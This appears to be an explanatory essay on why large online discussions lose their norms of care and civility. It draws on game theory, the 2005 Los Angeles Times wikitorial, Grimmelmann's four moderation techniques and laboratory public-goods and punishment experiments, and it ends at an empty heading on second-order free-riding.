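# Norms, defection and moderators in large discussions: what game theory and the evidence show

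## Discussion norms as a public good, and what a moderator adds

A norm of discourse is a shared expectation about how to take part in a discussion, such as reading before replying, checking a claim before posting it, conceding errors and staying civil. A participant who keeps such a norm gives up some time or pride, and most of the benefit goes to others in the thread. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, meaning that the group cannot keep any member from enjoying it and one member's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A participant can therefore free-ride, enjoying a careful discussion without adding any care to it. A participant defects by breaking a norm for private gain, or to save effort, while others keep it. To deal with this, many discussions have a moderator, which is a person, group or program with recognised power to admit, remove, rank or sanction contributions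 or participants. Game theory explains fairly exactly when people will keep such norms unaided and what a moderator changes.

### The wikitorial and Wikipedia

On Friday 17 June 2005 the Los Angeles Times published an editorial about the Iraq War on its website and invited readers to rewrite it. The newspaper called this a "wikitorial", after the wiki, a web page that readers can edit. Nearly 1,000 people registered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Wikitorial’ Pulled Due to Vandalism*, and the early contributions were fairly high-minded apart from some profanity. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, volunteered to help oversee the discussion and soon encouraged contributors to split the text into an anti-war version and one in favour of staying in Iraq. The deputy editor who had been watching the page stopped for the night after midnight on Saturday, and pornographic images then began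 to appear. At about 4 a.m. somebody phoned the general manager of the paper's internet operation, who ordered the feature shut down.

The wikitorial ran on the same software as Wikipedia, which had by then survived four years of open editing. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) attributes the difference to moderation. Wikipedia's volunteers patrol recent changes and undo vandalism, and some run bots that do the same automatically. Administrators can restrict a contested page to registered users or to themselves, and can ban repeat offenders. Each article has a talk page where editors argue about what the norms require. The wikitorial had no comparable group cleaning up, no place for contributors to work out norms, and no long-term reputations they could use to judge whom to trust.

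Grimmelmann also writes that the newspaper had no way to block persistent offenders, which seems too strong. *Wikitorials and Wikipedia* (2005), a report in Wikipedia's newsletter, the Signpost, records that contributors needed an account, and that when one of them moved the page to an inappropriate title, somebody undid the move and blocked the offender within five minutes. The newspaper could therefore block offenders, but it had too few people to do it. This was by design, because the editor of the editorial page had planned to "filter it very lightly". On Saturday, Slashdot, a popular technology news site, featured the page, and several attacks followed within hours.

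Two cases cannot show that moderation alone made the difference. The newspaper had also set people who disagreed about a war to work on a single text that had to take a side, which an encyclopedia article is supposed to avoid. The technology writer Dan Gillmor thought the newspaper should try again, because good contributors outnumber bad ones and would in time have made the vandalism pointless. According to The Longest Now's *LA Times Learns about Wiki Vandalism* (2005), Wales was less hopeful and thought that policing a wiki is very difficult without a giant community of guardians. Both men were counting on well-meaning people to do the guarding, but they disagreed about whether those people would turn up in time, which depends on their incentives.

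### Four techniques of moderation

Grimmelmann defines moderation as the governance mechanisms that "structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and ...". This definition covers both a reader who writes "no spoilers" under a post and a paid employee who deletes the post. He sorts moderators' work into four techniques.

Excluding keeps unwanted people out. The organiser of a mailing list may vet each subscriber in advance, or a site may admit everyone and ban those who misbehave. Pricing requires money or time from people who want to take part. A one-time registration fee of $5 deters many casual troublemakers, and a long form has a similar effect. Organising shapes what reaches readers by deleting, editing, labelling, ranking and filtering posts. Norm-setting means getting members to adopt the group's expectations as their own, by stating rules, praising good posts, explaining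 removals and initiating newcomers.

He regards norm-setting as the most important of the four and the hardest, because moderators cannot create a norm by announcing it. He cites evidence that commenters write worse posts after other readers punish them, but do not improve much after other readers reward them. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) draws on his account of norm-setting and argues that moderators should be able to explain why they reward a post as well as why they remove one. Whether positive explanations strengthen norms remains an open question.

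The techniques must protect servers of limited capacity, which members can overuse, while encouraging contributions, which members can share without limit but tend to undersupply. These aims conflict because restricting access protects the servers but keeps out contributors. Grimmelmann lists four things that can go wrong: congestion of the servers, a cacophony in which readers cannot find what they want, abuse such as harassment and trolling, and manipulation, in which partisans skew what others see. He classes the duelling pro-war and anti-war edits to the wikitorial as manipulation and the pornography as abuse. Undersupply of care is less conspicuous than any of these problems but is the easiest to model.

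### Careful commenting as a public-goods game

Take a discussion with N members. In each round, which might be a day or a thread, every member has an amount of effort e and puts some part of it into care for the discussion: checking, reading, phrasing things civilly. Write gᵢ for the part that member i contributes. Each unit of care that anyone contributes pays m to every member, the contributor included. Member i's payoff is

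πᵢ = e − gᵢ + m·Σgⱼ

where the sum runs over all N members. Economists call m the marginal per-capita return. The model is a public-goods game, with a conflict between private and common interest, when m lies between 1/N and 1.

Because m is below 1, a member who contributes a unit gets back only m and loses 1 − m. This is true whatever the others contribute, so in a single round she always does best by contributing nothing, which makes it her dominant choice. But because m is above 1/N, each unit contributed returns a total of mN to the group, which is more than 1. Each member therefore ends the round with mNe if everyone contributes everything, but with only e if everyone contributes nothing.

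In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) had students play this game in groups of four, with m = 0.5. A student earned $1 for each token she kept, while each token she invested paid $0.50 to every member of the group, including her. If each student has one token, they each earn $2 when everyone invests and $1 when no one does. If only one student keeps her token, she earns $2.50 and the other three earn $1.50 each.

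The model assumes that commenters gain nothing from taking care except the share m that comes back. But some commenters also enjoy getting things right or want others to think well of them, and a member whose total private return reaches 1 has no reason to free-ride. Real people do behave better than the one-round prediction, at least at first. Students in public goods experiments typically start by contributing about half of what they have.

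### Repetition and group size

Members of a forum interact repeatedly, so they can make their future care depend on how careful others are now. This helps only if no one knows which round is the last. In a known last round, no one has future cooperation to lose, so everyone free-rides. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In one version of their experiment, which resembles an open-ended forum, Anderson and colleagues avoided this by throwing a die after each round and stopping on a six, so there was always a 5/6 chance of another round.

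The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a member puts on the next round compared with this one. It covers both her patience and the chance that she will still be there. Suppose that members follow a rule game theorists call a grim trigger, under which everyone contributes everything until the first lapse and nothing afterwards.

A member who defects under the rule keeps her e and still collects m(N − 1)e from the others, which is (1 − m)e more than she would have had by contributing. From the next round on she gets e instead of mNe, so she loses (mN − 1)e every time. The weights on those later rounds are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is the better course if the one-time gain is no larger than the weighted losses:

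(1 − m)e ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·(mN − 1)e

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(N − 1))

In the students' game, a defector gains $0.50 once and loses $1 in every later round. The threshold for the chance of continuing is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and the game's 5/6 chance is well above it. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) gives the general proof that full contribution can be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

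One might expect the threshold to rise with N. Whether it does depends on what happens to m as the group grows.

| Group size N | Lowest δ, with m fixed at 0.5 | Lowest δ, with mN fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |

With m fixed, each member gains as much from a checked claim in a crowd as in a small group. A large group therefore loses so much if it collapses that even very impatient members will not risk it. With mN fixed, the total benefit of a unit of care stays the same but is divided among more people as the group grows. That is closer to a busy forum, where each member reads a limited number of comments a day, so the average comment has no more readers in a large forum than in a small one. The threshold now rises with N but stays below 1/(mN), here one third, however large the group. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group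 size on public good provision*, reached a still more favourable result in a related model with the level of provision fixed. The critical discount parameter falls towards zero as the group grows, so cooperation is feasible in a large market. The same contrast between fixed m and fixed mN appears in single-round experiments. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) reports that larger groups cooperate more if the total benefit grows with their size and less if it is constant.

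### What the simplest model leaves out

In the simplest model, then, group size alone does not prevent cooperation. If large discussions do go bad more easily, as most people who have run one believe, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

The grim trigger works only if nobody slips. If each member has a 1% chance of an accidental lapse in any round, a group of four will go about 25 rounds on average before the first lapse, while a group of 100 will usually have one within two rounds. Members must also notice a lapse. In the right-hand column of the table, one defector lowers the others' earnings by a quarter in a group of four but by 1% in a group of 100, which nobody could tell from ordinary variation in the quality of a thread.

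Turnover directly lowers δ. With a threshold of 0.33, a visitor who has a one in four chance of coming back has no reason to contribute, however patient she is, and the people who followed the Slashdot link to the wikitorial were probably even less likely to return. Members may also be willing to help but temporarily unable to. *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2016) models this case. In the model, group growth has two opposite effects on cooperation, and the free-riding effect is stronger in relatively large groups. Readers' attention is also scarce. If growth crowds the page enough to reduce mN to, say, 1.2, the threshold for 100 members rises to 0.83.

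Under a grim trigger, 99 people give up a good discussion for ever because one person was careless, and they bear most of the damage. The threat is hard to believe because members would be foolish to carry it out. Rebuking or reporting the offender does far less harm to the group, but it is a burden on whoever does it, so everyone would rather somebody else did.

Even if people never erred and saw everything, a group might still fail to cooperate. Anderson and colleagues point out that contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a member who expects no care from others gains nothing by supplying it alone. The threshold therefore marks only where good conduct is possible, and a group may not achieve it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed experiments on the two-player version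 of the problem and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. That does not mean people will cooperate wherever they could.

### How a moderator changes the payoffs

Suppose now that a moderator detects a withheld unit of care with probability p and imposes a penalty F on the person responsible, measured in the same units as effort. Withholding the unit saves 1 − m and costs pF on average, so complying is the better choice when

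pF > 1 − m

With 100 members and mN = 3, m is 0.03 and the gain from withholding is 0.97. If the moderator catches one lapse in five, the penalty deters withholding only if it exceeds 0.97/0.2 = 4.85, nearly five times the effort the member saved.

This condition depends on neither the discount factor nor anyone else's behaviour. A visitor who will never return has the same reason to comply as a regular, provided that the penalty reaches her. A member complies even if she expects everyone else to free-ride, so the bad equilibrium disappears. The penalty also falls only on the defector, so the other 99 don't have to punish her by defecting themselves and ruining the discussion.

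Moderators' mistakes are unfair and also weaken deterrence. If moderators punish careful members with probability q, members who comply can still be punished, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1 − m. In the example, a 5% rate of wrongful punishment would raise the necessary penalty from 4.85 to about 6.5.

The size of a discussion matters again when a moderator has to detect lapses. A moderator who can read 200 comments a day sees a fifth of them when members post 1,000, and a fiftieth when they post 10,000. If she catches every lapse she reads, the penalty has to rise from 4.85 to 48.5 to have the same effect. Griffin, Mercer and colleagues (2012) found a similar relation in *Two Species Evolutionary Game Model of User and Moderator Dynamics*, which models a forum like Reddit. Their users play a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and incur a penalty whenever they meet a moderator while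 defecting. A state in which all users cooperate and all moderators are well disposed towards them is stable when the penalty exceeds n/(2(1 − n)), where n is the share of ordinary users in the population and the payoff for cheating a cooperative user is 1. This threshold is 4.5 when one person in ten is a moderator, and 49.5 when one in a hundred is.

In Griffin and colleagues' model, universal defection under harsh moderators is also stable for a range of penalties, from 4.5 to 11.25 when one participant in ten is a moderator. A penalty that is enough to maintain order in a forum can therefore fail to restore it once it is lost. The payoffs were chosen for simplicity, so the figures illustrate this relation and are not measurements of any real forum. The pattern is consistent with the experience of the blogger Jason Kottke, quoted by Grimmelmann, that a site is very hard to clean up after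 its owner has ignored incivility for two years.

Griffin and colleagues also assumed that users cannot easily leave, but on most forums they can. This limits how large F can be, because the worst a moderator can usually do is ban an account, and the owner then loses only what the account was worth to her. Grimmelmann notes in a footnote that exclusion deters only people who have enough invested in their identity in the community. In the example, someone who values her account at less than 0.97 will not comply even if the moderator is certain to catch her.

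A moderator therefore has reason to work on every term of the condition, and the four techniques differ in which terms they affect. Exclusion supplies the penalty, and a registration fee raises it because a banned member must pay again to return. Organising mostly reduces the gain from defecting. A vandal gets little enjoyment from an edit that vanishes within a minute, and Grimmelmann observes that vandals on Wikipedia who do not succeed quickly tend to give up quickly. Speed matters for the same reason, and one practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) remarked that a scammer who has three days before anyone acts is likely to think the effort worthwhile. Another thought that people break rules more when the rules are unclear to them. A moderator can address this by setting norms well, which a penalty cannot do, and members who come to share a norm do not need to be monitored.

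The wikitorial closely fits this explanation. Somebody was watching for most of Saturday, so misconduct had a fair chance of drawing a response. After midnight p fell to nearly zero, and F was only the loss of an account that a vandal had opened that weekend.

Norm-setting takes the least effort of the techniques once it has worked, but growth damages it most. Grimmelmann writes that twenty people can run a discussion on unspoken consensus but twenty thousand cannot. Larger groups write their rules down. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers of Mastodon, a social network whose servers each set their own rules. On average, servers with ten times as many users had 34% more rules and 53% more words in them, and their rules scored about eight points lower on a 100-point readability scale. The study compared servers of different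 sizes rather than following the same servers as they grew, and the correlation between size and number of rules is moderate, at 0.33. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to replace consensus with a rulebook, because the servers with the most newcomers to instruct tend to have the rules that are hardest to read.

Organising fares better, because the average of a thousand readers' ratings is more reliable than any one moderator's opinion. But people still have to do the rating, just as they have to read the reports and issue the bans. Grimmelmann describes how a growing community first becomes too large for one person to moderate, and later too large for any team of reasonable size. He calculated that, at 2015 upload rates, YouTube would have needed three shifts of 6,000 people to watch every video before it appeared. Volunteers who do some of this work are also contributing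 to a public good, and face the same temptation to leave it to others.

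## Free-riding in laboratory groups of different sizes

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that people in large groups leave the work to one another. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) he concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". In a small group, some member may value the shared good enough to provide it alone. In a group of moderate size nobody will do that, but one member's contribution still makes a noticeable difference. In a large group it doesn't, so Olson thought a rational member would give nothing. He thought this was true even of unselfish members, because their contributions wouldn't noticeably help the others.

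### The reply from jointness of supply

Oliver and Marwell (1988) replied in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of size depends on what the good costs. In one example where Olson is right, members of a university department share computer terminals, and anyone who buys one must let everybody use it. A terminal bought for a department of 100 improves each member's access a tenth as much as one bought for a department of ten, so a buyer in the larger department must value access ten times as highly before she will pay.

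Many goods, unlike terminals, cost the same however many people enjoy them. Economists call this jointness of supply, and a bridge is the usual example. A larger group has an advantage in providing such goods because it is more likely to include someone willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres that can join an international network if one user pays the whole fee. If one user in 100 is willing and able to pay it, a centre with n users has at least one such person with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten users, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

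A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In Oliver and Marwell's example, users are asked to chip in for a $125 software package, and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give the same amount, it takes 25 users to buy the package. If a few would give much more than the rest, the most generous users can cover the cost between them. This takes 15 people in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

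A good answer on a forum is a jointly supplied good. It takes an hour to write whether ten people read it or ten thousand, and a bigger readership is more likely to include someone who knows the answer and is willing to write it down. Checking other people's claims is more like buying terminals, because the work grows with the number of people posting. The reply fits civility worst, because one civil member isn't enough for everybody in the way that one good answer may be. The same formula also applies to troublemakers. If one member in 100 is ready to insult people, a forum of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a forum of 1,000 almost certainly has several.

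Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that collective action almost never consists of tiny contributions from thousands of isolated people. They write that most of the work in social movements comes from a small number of very active participants. Norms of discourse require small contributions from nearly everyone, so their reply gives more reason to expect that large discussions will produce answers than that they will maintain their norms.

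### Changing size and return separately

Olson's large groups have more members than his small ones, and each member gets back less from a contribution. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested these two differences separately. Their subjects played the public-goods game described above in groups of four and ten, with the marginal per-capita return m set at 0.30 or 0.75. Larger groups contributed less when m fell as the group grew. When m stayed the same, the groups of ten gave no less than the groups of four and, if anything, slightly more.

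In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) studied larger groups, of up to 100 people, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. The largest groups could not fit in a laboratory, so most of the students logged in once every few days, for ten rounds, to divide 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. These students earned up to three extra points on a course average out of 100. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing.

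When m was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten, but when m was 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Playing for course credit instead of cash apparently doesn't explain the large groups' higher contributions, because three groups of 40 that played for cash, at over $900 per session, contributed even more.

The figures for the groups of 100 also understate how cooperative the active members were. In the second half of the game, 35–45% of the students missed each round, and the group as a whole contributed 30–40% of its tokens. If 40% were absent and the average contribution was 35%, those who took part gave about 58% of their tokens.

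These results do not refute Olson's argument, though, because each contribution returned so much to the group. In a group of 100 with m at 0.30, a token worth one cent to its owner pays the group 30 cents, whereas Olson had in mind contributions that hardly anyone would notice. When Isaac and colleagues cut m to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions decayed to the low levels usual in groups of four with m at 0.30. In both cases, a token returned 1.2 times its value to the group.

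They also calculated how much the others must give, on average, before a contributor does better than she would if nobody gave anything. As a fraction of her own contribution, this is

(1 − m)/(m(N − 1))

which is the same expression as the patience threshold derived earlier. Both compare what a contributor gives up, 1 − m, with what she can get from the other N − 1 members. The fraction is 0.78 for four people with m at 0.30, 0.83 for 40 people with m at 0.03, and only 0.02 for 100 people with m at 0.30. Across the experiments, contributions were lower where it was higher. The students knew which round was the last, so in theory patience gave them no reason to cooperate. They nevertheless behaved as if the size of the possible gain mattered.

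### Large groups with very small returns

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested Olson's case more directly in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019). They connected laboratories at four German universities, with a silent video link so that students could see that the others were real. Across all their experiments, 5,160 students took part for cash. In each of ten rounds, each student had €1.20 to divide and then learned the group's average contribution. The table gives ten of the thirteen conditions that used the connected laboratories, arranged by mN, the total return to the group from one unit. Each condition had eight groups.

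| mN | Group size N | m | Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 12.0% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.2 | 30 | 0.04 | 10.3% | 26.4% | 4.0% |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.02 | 11.1% | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 41.8% | 12.6% |
| 2.0 | 100 | 0.02 | 13.4% | 32.1% | 3.7% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 | 19.0% | 35.6% | 7.1% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 0.04 | 20.2% | 35.6% | 7.5% |
| 3.6 | 30 | 0.12 | 25.6% | 37.4% | 14.8% |
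| 3.6 | 60 | 0.06 | 26.0% | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| 4.0 | 100 | 0.04 | 22.8% | 39.1% | 7.7% |

Groups of 100 in which a contributor got back four cents per euro gave 22.8% on average, which was not significantly different from the 26.9% in groups of eight with a return of 25 cents. With the return fixed, moving from 60 members to 100 raised contributions by between two and three percentage points. Doubling the return from two cents to four raised them by about nine points, so the return mattered much more than group size.

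Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. The averages support this, but someone defending Olson could cite the last column, where groups of 100 end at 3.7% and 7.7%. Small groups also did badly, which is partly why the large groups did about as well by comparison.

For a busy forum, where each comment reaches a limited number of readers, the most useful comparison is between groups with the same mN. Between 20 and 60 members, size makes almost no difference. The exception is at an mN of 2, where groups of 100 gave half as much as groups of eight. Isaac and colleagues had similarly found that groups of four gave more than groups of ten with mN at 3, but that there was no discernible difference between groups of 40 and 100 with mN at 30. Spreading a fixed benefit over more people thus seems to reduce contributions mainly while the group is still small.

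Weimann and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gap between m and 1/N, the lowest return at which contributing helps the group. They suggest that a wide gap makes it obvious that everyone gains if everyone contributes, and that widening it further then adds little. The gap is 0.125 in the groups of eight and 0.01 in the groups of 100 with the same mN. They formed this idea after their first experiments and then ran eight new conditions to test it. In most of their regressions, the gap predicted contributions better than mN or the share of members who must contribute for cooperation to pay. However, they inferred what was obvious to students from the payoffs and did not measure it.

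### Why contributions decline

In every row of the table, contributions fall steeply between the first round and the tenth. In a 1988 experiment, the economist James Andreoni restarted the game after contributions had declined, and they recovered. That should not happen if contributions fall simply because students learn that free-riding earns them more.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found a better explanation by first asking 140 students in Zurich how much they would give in a group of four. Each student answered for all 21 possible average contributions by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers were binding for one randomly chosen member of each group, so an untruthful answer could cost money. Conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, made up 55% of the students, while 23% gave nothing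 whatever the others did. Another 12% matched the others up to a point and then gave less, and the other 10% fitted no category.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds with m at 0.4, in groups reshuffled each round to reduce any strategic reason for generosity. Before seeing each result, they guessed what the others would contribute. Contributions declined in all six sessions and were almost always lower than students expected. Students then revised their expectations partway towards what they had seen.

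Most people base their contribution on what others give, but give slightly less. If everyone expects the others to repeat the last round's average and gives 90% of it, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall below 4 by the tenth round, although nobody set out to free-ride. In simulations based on their estimates, Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions would decline even in a group with no outright free-riders.

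In a discussion, this means a norm can decay even if no bad people join. A member who checks her claims slightly less carefully than she believes others do may think she is doing her share. Her beliefs about the others also depend on what she notices, so if careless comments attract more attention than careful ones, she will underestimate how careful the others are and lower her own standard further, though none of these experiments tested that.

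The decline is slower when people expect to go on playing. Isaac and colleagues ran two 40-round games in groups of ten, and contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. In a single 60-round game, contributions fell from 51% to 19.2%. Contributions had fallen further by the last rounds of a shorter game than at the same point in a longer one, which suggests that people also think about the rounds still to come, although the players in the long games had taken part in earlier experiments. Isaac and colleagues proposed that players contribute as a signal, hoping others will follow. Weimann and colleagues doubt this because contributions followed the same pattern in groups of 100, where nobody can expect one contribution to noticeably change the average. Signalling may still explain some behaviour in small groups, where others can see the signal.

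### Repeated dilemmas with no known end

A forum has no announced last round, so its members might cooperate more than students who know their game ends after ten rounds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, studied groups of two, three, four, six and nine in games that ended at a random time, after a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. They saw what proportion of the group was cooperating, but in groups larger than two they could not tell who was defecting. Each student played 21 games, changing groups between games.

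In the basic version, a defector earned 10 points plus 8 times the share of the others who were cooperating, while a cooperator earned 6 plus the same amount. Cooperating lowered a player's own earnings by 4 points and raised the rest of the group's by 8 in total, however many people shared them. This is close to a comment with a fixed number of readers. Everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if none did, and a lone defector earned 18. She gained 4 points for one round and lost 4 in every later one, so the patience threshold was 0.5 for every group size. In earlier experiments the threshold had changed with the number of players.

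Cooperation nevertheless fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, averaged over this version and two others with a greater temptation to defect or a greater loss from cooperating alone. Full cooperation was common only in groups of two and three. Larger groups lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute. With practice, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in groups of four or more.

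The explanation that Martínez-Martínez and Normann favour is strategic uncertainty, meaning a player's doubt about which strategy the others have chosen. Suppose each of the others follows a grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects from the start. Cooperating costs 4 points in the first round. It brings 4 points in every later round, but only if all N − 1 others started out cooperating, which has probability p^(N−1). It is therefore the better choice when

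p^(N−1) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

If δ is 5/6, as in the die-rolling game described earlier, a player in a pair needs to believe that her partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.2. The required probability for each of the other players is 0.58 in a group of four, 0.82 in a group of nine and more than 0.98 in a group of 100. She is patient enough to cooperate in all of these groups, but cooperation is harder in larger ones because she must trust more people.

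Larger groups cooperated less, as the theory predicts, but the theory understates the problem. In the experiment δ was about 0.998 for each tenth of a second, so cooperating was worthwhile for a player in a group of nine who gave each of the others at least a 45% chance of cooperating. By the usual standard, which assumes even odds, cooperation was the safer choice in every group, yet the larger groups still failed to cooperate. The results for the simple choice between cooperating and defecting come from only three sessions, with about 70 students in total. The effect of size was also weaker in the two harsher versions of the game, and in the one with the greater temptation to defect it was not statistically significant, probably because cooperation was already low in small groups.

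*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) also found that strategic uncertainty makes cooperation harder in larger groups, comparing groups of two, four and ten. Its payoff rule was stricter. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, a player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. Coordination improved when players could talk to one another. This is encouraging for forums, where members can talk as much as they like, although ten people can agree on a plan much more easily than ten thousand.

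### From tokens to comments

These experiments give little support to Olson's claim in its general form. Adding members does not reduce contributions if each member's return stays the same, and may increase them slightly. Two narrower claims have more support. The first is that contributions fall if growth crowds the discussion enough to reduce the value of a contribution to each reader. The second is that cooperation that depends on nearly everyone taking part becomes fragile once there are more than about three people, because each must trust all the others. The second claim also helps to explain why public-goods experiments found so little effect of group size. Most of them started with groups of four or more, in which full cooperation was already rare.

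Dividing tokens in a laboratory is very different from commenting in a thread. The students knew m and N exactly and usually learned the group's average after every round, while a commenter knows none of these. The worst a student could do was give nothing, but a commenter can ruin a discussion that others have worked on. Weimann and colleagues also point out that members of real small groups talk face to face and develop norms, so anonymous games represent large groups better than small ones. The experiments may therefore understate how much a discussion loses when it grows too large for everyone to know each other.

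Care also comes in degrees, and that may make matters worse. Martínez-Martínez and Normann ran a version in which players set their level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was much lower than when players had to choose between all and nothing, because too few were willing to raise their own level first, even though the slider let them start with a little cooperation and increase it as others responded. In these games a player who was disappointed in the others could respond only by cooperating less, which hurt those who were still cooperating as much as those who were not.

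## Punishment by peers and by an authority in laboratory groups

Withdrawing cooperation in response to a defector also works less well as the group grows. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson showed why in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). In their model, groups play a repeated public-goods game, and strategies that earn more become more common. Reciprocators cooperate as long as enough others cooperated in the previous round. If they tolerate a few defectors, a lone defector can free-ride safely, so defection spreads. If they tolerate none, they can resist defectors once nearly everyone is a reciprocator, but they can hardly spread while they are rare, because a single defector ends cooperation for the whole group.

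Suppose reciprocators are rare but tend to meet one another, so that each groupmate of a reciprocator has a 1 in 4 chance of also being one. The chance that a reciprocator's group is fully cooperative is then 1 in 4 for a pair, 1 in 64 for a group of four and 1 in 262,144 for a group of ten. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

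Punishing only the defector avoids this problem, but standard game theory predicts that selfish people who gain nothing from punishing won't pay to do it.

### Talk and fines over a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner tested that prediction in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). They used a common-pool resource, which, like a fishery, is hard to keep people out of and leaves less for others whenever someone takes from it. They compared what groups achieved by talking (a covenant), by fining one another (a sword) and by doing both. Groups of eight students divided tokens between the resource and a safe investment. Each student gained by putting more into the resource, but together they could easily put in so much that it returned almost nothing.

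*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the share of the maximum possible yield that the groups obtained when each student had 25 tokens a round, which created a strong temptation to overuse the resource.

| What the students could do | Share of maximum yield |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% |
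| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on their own rules and fines | 93% |

The negative figure means that these students did slightly worse than if they had left the resource alone.

Students who could talk to each other broke their agreements only 13% of the time, although theory predicted that talk would make no difference because nobody could enforce a promise. They could see the group's total investment but not who had exceeded the agreed amount, so they scolded the culprit without knowing who it was ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"). Culprits then tended to go back to what they had promised.

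Fining worked less well. A student could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. Students fined each other far more often than the predicted rate of zero, and mostly fined those who had taken the most. Yield improved, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. Some students who had been fined also took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on people who had taken little, whom they suspected of fining them.

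One discussion followed by fining gave 85%, or 69% after fees and fines. That is only seven points better than talk alone, although the comparison is rough because the groups that could only talk did so before every round. Six groups met to decide on their own rules, and the best results came from the four that adopted an agreement with fines of their own choosing. Students in those four groups broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The two groups that did not adopt one reached 56%. Since the groups decided for themselves, the four may simply have had more cooperative members.

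Later evidence is less favourable to fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a public good whose returns were not proportional to contributions. Peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without informal agreements, while the agreements were significantly more effective. Ostrom also observed that students responded to a broken agreement by scolding or fining and then carrying on, rather than with the grim trigger that theorists use to prove that cooperation is possible.

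### Paying to punish free-riders

In Ostrom's games, members of the same group met repeatedly, so they could benefit later from fining a defector if the fine made her cooperate. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the public-goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. Others changed every round, which removed most of this motive for punishing, because a student had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again.

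In half of the rounds, students saw each member's contribution and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Changing groups | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Without punishment, all rounds | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| With punishment, all rounds | 11.5 | 17.0 |
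| Without punishment, last round | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| With punishment, last round | 12.3 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of students gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. The further a student's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more heavily they punished her. In fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut her earnings by about two-thirds.

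Fehr and Gächter attribute such punishment to anger. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), they repeated the experiment with groups in which nobody met the same person twice. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from its target. Contributions again rose when players could punish and fell when they could not, although only the target's later partners, not the punisher, could benefit from any improvement in the target's behaviour.

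The groups with changing members are the better model for a large forum, where a commenter may never again meet the person she rebukes. Punishment raised contributions in these groups but did not produce a common standard. In the last round, contributions ranged from none of a student's tokens to all of them, and the most common choice, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14% of contributions. Students who met new people every round lacked the shared history that members of a fixed group could use to work out what the others expected.

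### Second-order free-riding

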